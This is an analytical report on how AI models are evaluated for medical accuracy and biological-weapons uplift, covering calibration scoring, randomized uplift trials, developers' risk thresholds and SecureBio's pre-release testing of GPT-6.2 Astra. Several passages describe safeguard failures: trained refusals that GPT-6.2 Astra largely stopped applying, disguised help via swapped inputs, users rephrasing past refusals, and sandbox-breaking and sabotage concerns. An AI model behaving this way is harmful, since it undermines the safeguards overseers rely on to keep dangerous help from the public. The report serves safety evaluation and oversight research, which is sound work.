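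In the wound study, MedGemma 4B recommended urgent surgery to remove tissue from a patient for whom the experts advised against removing any. This serious mistake counts the same in the scores as choosing the wrong dressing. A rubric can give dangerous mistakes more weight, but the average may still hide them. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that on HealthBench, worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

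A doctor also needs to know when to distrust an answer. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Microsoft Research lists the lack of calibrated confidence as a critical gap in current radiology models.

The newer version of RadLE tests this directly. The model gives its confidence on a scale from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. If an answer gains or loses *s* points and has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *sp* − *s*(1 − *p*) = *s*(2*p* − 1). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when *p* is above one half.

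The maximum score is 2,000 for 200 cases, or 10 points each. Suppose one model answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. It scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A second model gets 100 right and 20 wrong, and answers "I don't know" for the other 80. It scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, twice the first model's score, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy but did not score highest on this measure. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 best recognized which cases to pass to a human. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less, especially open-weight and medical models, which attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. The radiologists' score was less than half the maximum, so these cases are also hard for people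 to judge with confidence.

By design, RadLE deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. If a wrong diagnosis did three times as much harm as a right one did good, a model should answer only when it was more than 75% sure, and the ranking of models might change. The wound study used nearly the opposite approach, giving hedged answers no credit. Training a model to do well on that study would teach it to sound certain, which RadLE would then penalize.

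Training can improve how well models judge their own uncertainty. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models to state their confidence when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. These models withheld answers when their confidence was below a set level, so they gave fewer wrong recommendations than the alternatives, which made a recommendation however hard the question was. Trials with people are needed to find out whether patients and clinicians would heed a model's low stated confidence.

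A single score can also hide poor performance on some patients or equipment. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test scans come from one manufacturer's scanner and 100 from another's. A model that is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second scores 87% overall, but at a hospital with the second scanner it would be wrong four times in ten. The same arithmetic applies to children when most test patients are adults, and to patients with dark skin when most photographs of skin conditions show pale skin.

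Sage-Med's 14 contributing institutions make its private tests more varied than a collection from one hospital, but an average over all of them cannot show whether a model fails at a particular one. RadLE is too small to compare groups of patients. Even its full set of MRI scans has only 13 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy on them ran from 25% to 67%. If a model were 80% accurate for one group of patients and 70% for another, a test would need about 150 patients in each group just for the expected difference to equal two standard errors. Hardly any groups in these studies are that large.

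## Trials of people working with the model

To test whether a model makes people more capable, researchers give it to one group, withhold it from another and compare the groups' performance. Uplift is the difference in performance. Researchers should assign people at random, because people who choose to use a model may already be more able or more determined.

Suppose a share *p* of people succeed at a task with the model and a share *q* succeed without it. Researchers can express uplift in three ways:

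- Difference = *p* − *q*
- Risk ratio = *p* / *q*
- Odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

If 17% of participants succeed with the model and 5% without it, the difference is 12 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3.4 and the odds ratio is 3.9. When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio, so mistaking it for a risk ratio overstates the uplift.

### Choices that decide the result

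The choice of participants depends on the danger being assessed. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, while its Critical level partly concerns experts. Novices have more to learn from a model than experts do but are less able to tell good advice from bad, so a trial of one group provides little evidence about the other.

Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so the control group needs supervision to keep it from using AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A fixed baseline also helps developers notice when small gains add up to a large one, which they might miss if they compared each model only with the one before it.

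A trial can miss uplift if its time limit is so short that nobody finishes, or so long that the control group can catch up. Researchers must also choose which version of the model to test. The ordinary version shows how much help the public could get from the model, and the helpful-only version shows how much they could get if the safeguards failed. Because trials are slow, researchers may have to test an early version. Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier helpful-only checkpoint and relied on automated tests to show that the final model was about as capable.

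Until recently, developers seldom ran trials of people working with their models. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial by only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude without safeguards.

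### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to do biology without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

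The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked four hours a day, five days a week. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Couriers shuffled the two groups' samples before delivering them, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used a model.

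The main measure of success, registered before the trial began, was completing all three of the middle tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, far higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

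The other results slightly favor the models, with the group using them having higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (*P* = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates for this task were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is a statistically significant difference. But because several tasks and two sets of participants were analyzed, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

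The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

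The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead is counted repeatedly. Still, the models seem to have helped people get started. Someone planning an attack would have to finish the tasks, but might have longer than the trial's eight weeks.

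The models in the trial could read images, and 60% of the participants with access to them uploaded at least one image. Neither uploading more images nor using the models more heavily predicted success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

When people were assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

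### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used models from the same period and found much greater uplift in entirely digital work. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models could consult several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

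With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so they were right roughly three and a half times as often but still wrong more than 80% of the time. The abstract gives the headline result as novices being 4.16 times more accurate with models, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test without models and 27.7% with them, above the virologists' average. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, though they had ample time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

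The design is weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. This controls for differences in ability, but the sample is small. The other 47 participants, who could program, did the longer computing tasks, and most of them did only one.

Models made no clear difference on one set of problems, a long exercise in virology. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hard part, which was finding it. If they are right, some of the uplift on the other tests came from finding information faster, and that uplift would be smaller for people who already knew where to look.

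The models had their ordinary safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no indication that the safeguards caused them trouble. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone. But they based this figure largely on what participants wrote in their answers, and someone who met a refusal and rephrased the question may not have mentioned it.

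The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied how people use AI models to write experimental procedures, the step between answering questions and doing experiments. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that novices with AI models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. The institute also checked in the laboratory that the procedures were feasible, which makes the result stronger evidence than a test score. However, a novice may still be unable to carry out a procedure they wrote, even if it works for a trained scientist.

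### Biologists writing a protocol

Anthropic gave a similar task to biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense. Each had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus from synthetic DNA, a procedure that scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times by itself, as an agent with additional tools. The table includes an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. The last column gives the chance that a protocol would avoid all 18 failures if each were equally likely and independent. If the average number of failures is *f*, that chance is (1 − *f*/18)^18.

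| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, but none of them produced a protocol that would have worked. The best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol would be notable. An average of 1.8 would imply a 15% chance that a protocol had no critical failures, but failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the real chance would be somewhat higher.

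Participants using the newer Opus 4.6 did worse than those using Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three, which may have affected the results. Each group had only about ten people, so the difference could also be due to chance. The system card also doesn't mention randomization, so the groups may have differed in ability.

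In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

### Expert teams

By mid-2026, Anthropic was testing whether a model could replace scarce specialists. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired each of five PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to devise a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Designing such a defense requires many of the same skills as planning an attack, but doesn't produce a dangerous plan.

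Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to be confident of this, and no team worked without the model, so the generalists might have done nearly as well by reading.

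Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names Frontier Design among the groups that tested the underlying model before release. The system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes exercises on phages and rare-earth elements. Participants had 16 hours, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 7.5 times as long as participants had.

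Yet no submission to date has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model may have saved people three weeks of work on plans that would probably fail. The saved time is still useful if an expert can repair the plan, and the highest-rated submission came from a team of phage experts. The system card describes the model as strong at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

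The figure of 15 days is an opinion, because nobody tried to reproduce the submissions. The participants' own assessments are also opinions: 13 of the 16 people in one exercise and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. Such statements should be treated with caution, because over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs had.

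*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rarest experts, but objects that this conclusion depends heavily on subjective grades from a few people. Of the three who judged the model's help with chemical weapons, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0 out of 4.

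### Patients and clinicians

Medical trials have found the same gap between the information a model can provide and what people get from it. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible cause and decide what kind of care to seek. The choices ranged from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would.

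When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right condition when a model suggested several. The models were worse at judging what care to seek than at identifying conditions. They chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on their own, compared with fewer than 44.2% for people using them.

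Doctors may not get the full benefit of a model either, even though they can describe a case properly. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors.

The strongest evidence that AI can help clinicians read images comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with the help of an AI program. The program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. This reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

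The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the new method was no worse on this measure, but not that it prevented such cancers.

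The MASAI program is a specialized tool that reads one kind of image and holds no conversation, so its success can't show that a general-purpose vision-language model would help a radiologist. But it suggests why some trials succeed and others don't. In MASAI, the program received every image automatically, and the screening service had decided in advance what each score would mean. A person using a chatbot has to decide what to ask, which details to include and how much to trust the answer.

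### Why people get less than the model can give

One possible explanation for the results in both biology and medicine is that novices seldom describe a problem as fully and precisely as a test question does. The novices in the laboratory trial had only four hours of training in how to use models.

Second, people have to recognize a wrong answer. Anthropic's testers found that knowledgeable users of Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that they would also be least likely to notice its errors there.

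Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. Distrust can also lower scores. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%, so people must often have rejected or failed to obtain a correct answer. But novices with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

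Laboratory work also requires manual skill. Suppose that success requires both good advice, which a novice gets with probability *a*, and good technique, which the novice has with probability *h*. If the two are independent, the chance of success is *ah*. With *h* at 10%, a model that raises *a* from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success from 5% to 9%. A trial of 150 people would probably be too small to detect this near-doubling. This may partly explain why the same generation of models had a large effect on computer-based tasks but no clear effect on laboratory work.

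### Trials of outdated models

Critics often object that trials finish too late. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do.

The objection is strongest against trials that find no uplift, because the next model released might provide some. Evidence of uplift remains useful after a model is obsolete, since a better model would probably help novices too. The objection applies especially to the laboratory trial, where one obstacle was that models gave people wrong DNA sequences. Developers can fix that even if novices don't become more skilled.

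Other obstacles will change more slowly. A better model does not improve anyone's manual skill, though it might give clearer instructions or detect from a photograph that something has gone wrong. Old trials also show which obstacles exist, so developers can test new models on those specifically. For instance, they could check whether a model now chooses the right DNA fragments before deciding whether to run another eight-week trial.

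A shorter trial, such as a 16-hour writing exercise, can finish before a release, but it omits laboratory work, where the uplift seems to be smallest. Developers could run short exercises on every major model and periodically repeat the laboratory trial with the same tasks and scoring. Each repetition would need a new control group because the internet also changes, and some of what novices find there will be published output from the models they are not allowed to use.

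## How scores are turned into a risk level

A capability threshold describes what a model would enable people to do, and no test or trial measures that directly. For example, it would be unethical to test whether a model helps novices build a weapon by letting them try. Developers therefore have to judge from test scores and trial results whether a model has reached the threshold.

### The three developers' thresholds

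OpenAI has two levels for biology and chemistry, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones.

Anthropic also has two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, whose current wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. CB-1 concerns help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it by replacing experts so scarce that there may be only hundreds of them in the world. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model would meet the threshold if it let that team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of those experts.

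Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026, the company added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | Critical: help for experts in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention |
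| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | CB-2: replacing scarce experts in the development of new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level: help for actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | CBRN uplift level 1: help for the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

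The companies' risk levels are not equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their higher levels for new threats, while Google DeepMind's two levels involve the same attackers and differ in the amount of harm. Neither of Google DeepMind's definitions gives a number of deaths or a cost, so assessors have to decide where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has observed that most published biological thresholds depend, with slight variations, on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise, compared with other available resources.

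A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with. If "other available resources" include competitors' models, every developer could conclude that its own model adds little, even though all the models together have made an attack much easier. Google DeepMind avoids this by measuring uplift against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's CB-2 uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Google DeepMind considers competitors later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, the company may judge that its own release adds little danger.

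Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model if it, or a successor, might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a score of 70 on some test corresponded to the critical level, and models gained up to 8 points between assessments. The alert threshold would have to be 62 or lower. If models instead gained up to 15 points, it would have to be 55 or lower. In practice, these thresholds may also draw on expert opinion, so they need not be numbers.

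When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. Usually this means adding safeguards, but if the company judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. This option is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it means that an alert commits the company only to examine the model more closely. The company publishes assessments of individual models, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers CBRN threats, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research.

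### Why OpenAI uses the 80th percentile

A score of 48% on a troubleshooting test means little without human scores to compare it with. On three of the four tests for High, OpenAI sets its indicative threshold at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, who does better than about four-fifths of the experts tested.

OpenAI does not explain why it chose the 80th percentile where it introduces the thresholds, but the definition of High suggests a reason. OpenAI believes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill, which a good adviser could partly make up for. A model that troubleshoots better than most experts might do the same. The median would be a weaker standard, since half of the experts would meet it, and the top score would depend on one person. The 80th percentile is a reasonable compromise, but there is no biological reason for advice to become dangerous at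 that point.

The 80th-percentile threshold is also hard to estimate from so few experts. If TroubleshootingBench's 12 experts were a random sample, the third-best, whose score roughly sets the threshold, would have a 90% chance of falling between the 56th and 93rd percentiles of all such experts. A threshold described as the 80th percentile could therefore be only slightly above the median.

On the fourth test, which covers tacit knowledge, the 80% threshold is the score of the experts' most common answers, not a percentile. A group's most common answers usually score higher than most of its members do, so this standard is probably more demanding.

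OpenAI has given a fuller reason for the 90% threshold on its retired DNA-design test. The model had to beat a simple program that anyone can use, so OpenAI reasoned that only a very high win rate would indicate a real change in what people could do. There is no similar argument connecting the 80th-percentile thresholds to the harm.

### From Astra's scores to its rating

Astra's precautionary High rating is based on three passes out of four, and one of those three depended on counting refusals as correct. OpenAI gives no rule for how many passes lead to a High rating.

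OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed. Without them, the case for rating Astra High looks weaker, with one pass, on virology, and one failure, on ProtocolQA. That would probably not have changed the decision, because such a mixed result would hardly show that Astra was safe to treat as less than High. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory trials with people might change its conclusion.

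The rating also covers chemistry, although all eight current tests concern biology. OpenAI focuses on biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as an indicator for the whole category. This works as long as a model's abilities in the two fields rise together. A model that improved sharply at chemistry alone could keep the same rating.

Astra passed none of the four tests for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that High safeguards were enough. The tests address only design, one of the obstacles that OpenAI lists, so the reasoning depends on design being a bottleneck. If the whole project fails whenever one step fails, a model that is bad at design cannot complete it alone, however good its ideas are.

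The argument is less convincing for a model that assists experts, which is the other way to reach Critical. A team that already had skilled designers might want the model for its ideas, and low design scores would then be poor evidence of how much it could help them. Two experts carried out OpenAI's exercise on dangerous new ideas with Astra's successor, but the exercise had no threshold.

### Ruling a risk out and showing that it exists

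A developer may treat a model as High because it can no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, even if no test has shown that it can. Question-and-answer tests are much better at ruling out a risk than at showing that it exists, because a model needs to know the answers to be a useful adviser, but knowing them is not enough.

For example, suppose that an assessor starts with a 20% suspicion that a new model could give a novice dangerous help. The assessor has a test that 95% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the assessor should then believe that:

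- After a failure, the chance of danger is (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 3%
- After a pass, the chance of danger is (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

Failing one of these tests almost rules out the risk, but in an invented example, passing raises its estimated probability only from 20% to 28%. As models improve and pass more of these tests, developers lose their easiest way of ruling out a risk and gain little evidence that it is real. Only slower methods, such as trials with novices, can then reduce the uncertainty.

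A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* questions whether it did in one of Anthropic's automated tests, in which the model designs RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens, which would cost $50 at the public version's price. The human participants had two to three hours, and their labor would cost much more. The reviewers estimate that people had between two and ten times the model's resources. If a larger budget would have raised the model's score, the published score is a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

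Developers need a rule for cases where they can neither rule out a risk nor show that it exists. Anthropic adopted one in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so uncertainty counted against the model.

### The first precautionary decisions

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used before. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model had done better than its predecessors in internal tests of advising novices on biological weapons. The company was "unable to rule out" that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that called for ASL-3, but it had not established that the model crossed the threshold.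 It later described the protections as "a precautionary decision".

OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology, also as a precaution. OpenAI had already said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach that level.

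Both companies thus accepted the burden of safeguards that might prove unnecessary. The alternative was to wait for proof, which might have come only after an attack. But a precautionary rating has no built-in end point, and more than a year after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI still describes its High rating for Astra as precautionary.

### The dispute over CB-2

Uncertainty has not had the same effect at Anthropic's higher level, CB-2. The company has concluded that Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 all fall short of that level, even though it cannot directly test whether a model could replace a world-leading weapons expert.

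*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that the definition of CB-2 favors the conclusion that a model has not crossed it. A developer needs evidence that the model can help with nearly the whole process, from design to deployment, to declare the threshold crossed, but needs to point to only one missing or uncertain part to declare that it hasn't been. Any test of a single skill will look suggestive but insufficient, so developers tend to decide that the threshold has not been crossed, even when everyone is acting in good faith.

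Anthropic changed the definition in May 2026. The earlier wording is in the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| | April 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| What the model does | Helps significantly | Replaces scarce, world-leading expertise |
| Potential harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

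Anthropic said it wanted the new definition to track the threat that concerned it more closely. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version is narrower because it considers only the replacement of scarce experts and ignores other ways of helping. This is true of the middle row. A model that let an expert team work ten times as fast without replacing anyone could have met the old definition but might not meet the new one. The last row, however, became broader and now covers some weapons that the old definition left out.

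The change took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The timing illustrates a wider worry that developers will reword thresholds to suit their models, though it does not show that Anthropic did so. thezvi expects developers to modify a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. He would still like them to honor thresholds they now think are mistaken, because people rushing to release a product are good at finding reasons why a rule should not apply.

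When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, thezvi agreed that it had not reached CB-2. His main objection is that Anthropic gives no number that would show a model had reached it. For example, Anthropic has not said whether the rating would have changed if graders had estimated that the expert teams' work would take 30 days without the model, instead of 15, or had given a plan 6 out of 10 for feasibility, instead of at most 3. Without such a number, each new model can be a little better than the last and still not seem different enough to change the rating. He doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

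Anthropic has given several reasons for relying on judgment. Tests chosen in advance may miss a new kind of risk, or may be so strict that harmless models fail them. The most accurate tests also change often, which made it impractical for the company's board to approve them beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Google DeepMind likewise says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

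The virology test supports them, since its threshold no longer distinguishes between new flagship models. If Anthropic had defined CB-2 by a score on a test like that, models might have met the definition long ago without being able to replace even one specialist.

But this argument is against fixing one number for years, and thezvi is asking for less. A developer can choose a new test for each model and still write down, before running it, which result would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic has done something close to this with its limit of 1.8 critical failures for virus protocols, and it could set a similar figure for feasibility before the next exercise with expert teams. The figure would be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could see whether the company kept to it.

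*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a more systematic version, with several warning levels below CB-2. Each would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how much human correction the model needs. If a model reached a warning level, the developer would have to add protections or justify not adding them. The proposal does not specify the levels, which is the hard part, especially for measures that rely on graders' estimates.

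More automated tests would make the judgments less dependent on a few graders. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had added no new automated tests for CB-2 since May 28, 2026, and warned that exercises needing many hours of expert time may not keep up with the models.

How much the dispute matters depends on what would change if a model crossed the threshold. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to share what it learns about the most likely threats with policymakers. It added protections against new weapons to Mythos 5 without declaring that the model had reached CB-2, so an attacker may already face much the same obstacles. A declaration would still matter, because protections that a company adds at its own discretion are easier to withdraw than those it has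 promised in advance and can be held to.

Anthropic has faced a similar problem with its threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Its solution was to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Tying an obligation to general capability, which is easier to measure, avoids some of the argument about whether a model has a particular dangerous ability.

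### No threshold for medical error

Like OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's have no threshold for medical error, so mistakes such as misreading chest X-rays would not by themselves move a model to a higher risk level. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in positions of trust, and automated research. Google DeepMind's cover CBRN threats, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

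The frameworks are meant for catastrophes. Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other problems to its usage rules and its research on social effects. OpenAI's framework requires a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable, which would probably exclude medical errors. These errors usually harm one person at a time, and a developer that notices a pattern can correct the model, though too late for patients already hurt.

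Small harms can still add up, even if no single day looks like a catastrophe. In a hypothetical case where a model answers 10 million health questions a day and one answer in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, the model would injure 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year.

A developer may hold back a model that gives poor medical advice, but these frameworks do not oblige it to.

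## Testing by outside bodies and legal duties before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them. Outside testers can check part of the evidence before a release, usually at the developer's invitation. For example, SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra and found a fault that OpenAI corrected before launch.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

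SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its first findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions, which were candidates for launch, on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

All the versions shared one underlying checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio needed several versions to answer different questions. The last column of this table shows how often each version refused requests in a test of one hazardous task.

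| Version | Safeguards | What it shows | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | None for biology | What the model is able to do | 0% |
| Classifiers off, as first supplied | Refusals trained into the model | Whether the model refuses without outside help | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated | Refusals trained into the model | Whether OpenAI's correction worked | 100% |
| Production | Trained refusals and classifiers | What the public would get | 100% |

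The production versions refused every request on this task throughout the assessment, so a tester with access only to them would have found nothing wrong. With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra itself refused almost no requests, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every such request under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio notes that the help could still apply to the dangerous one.

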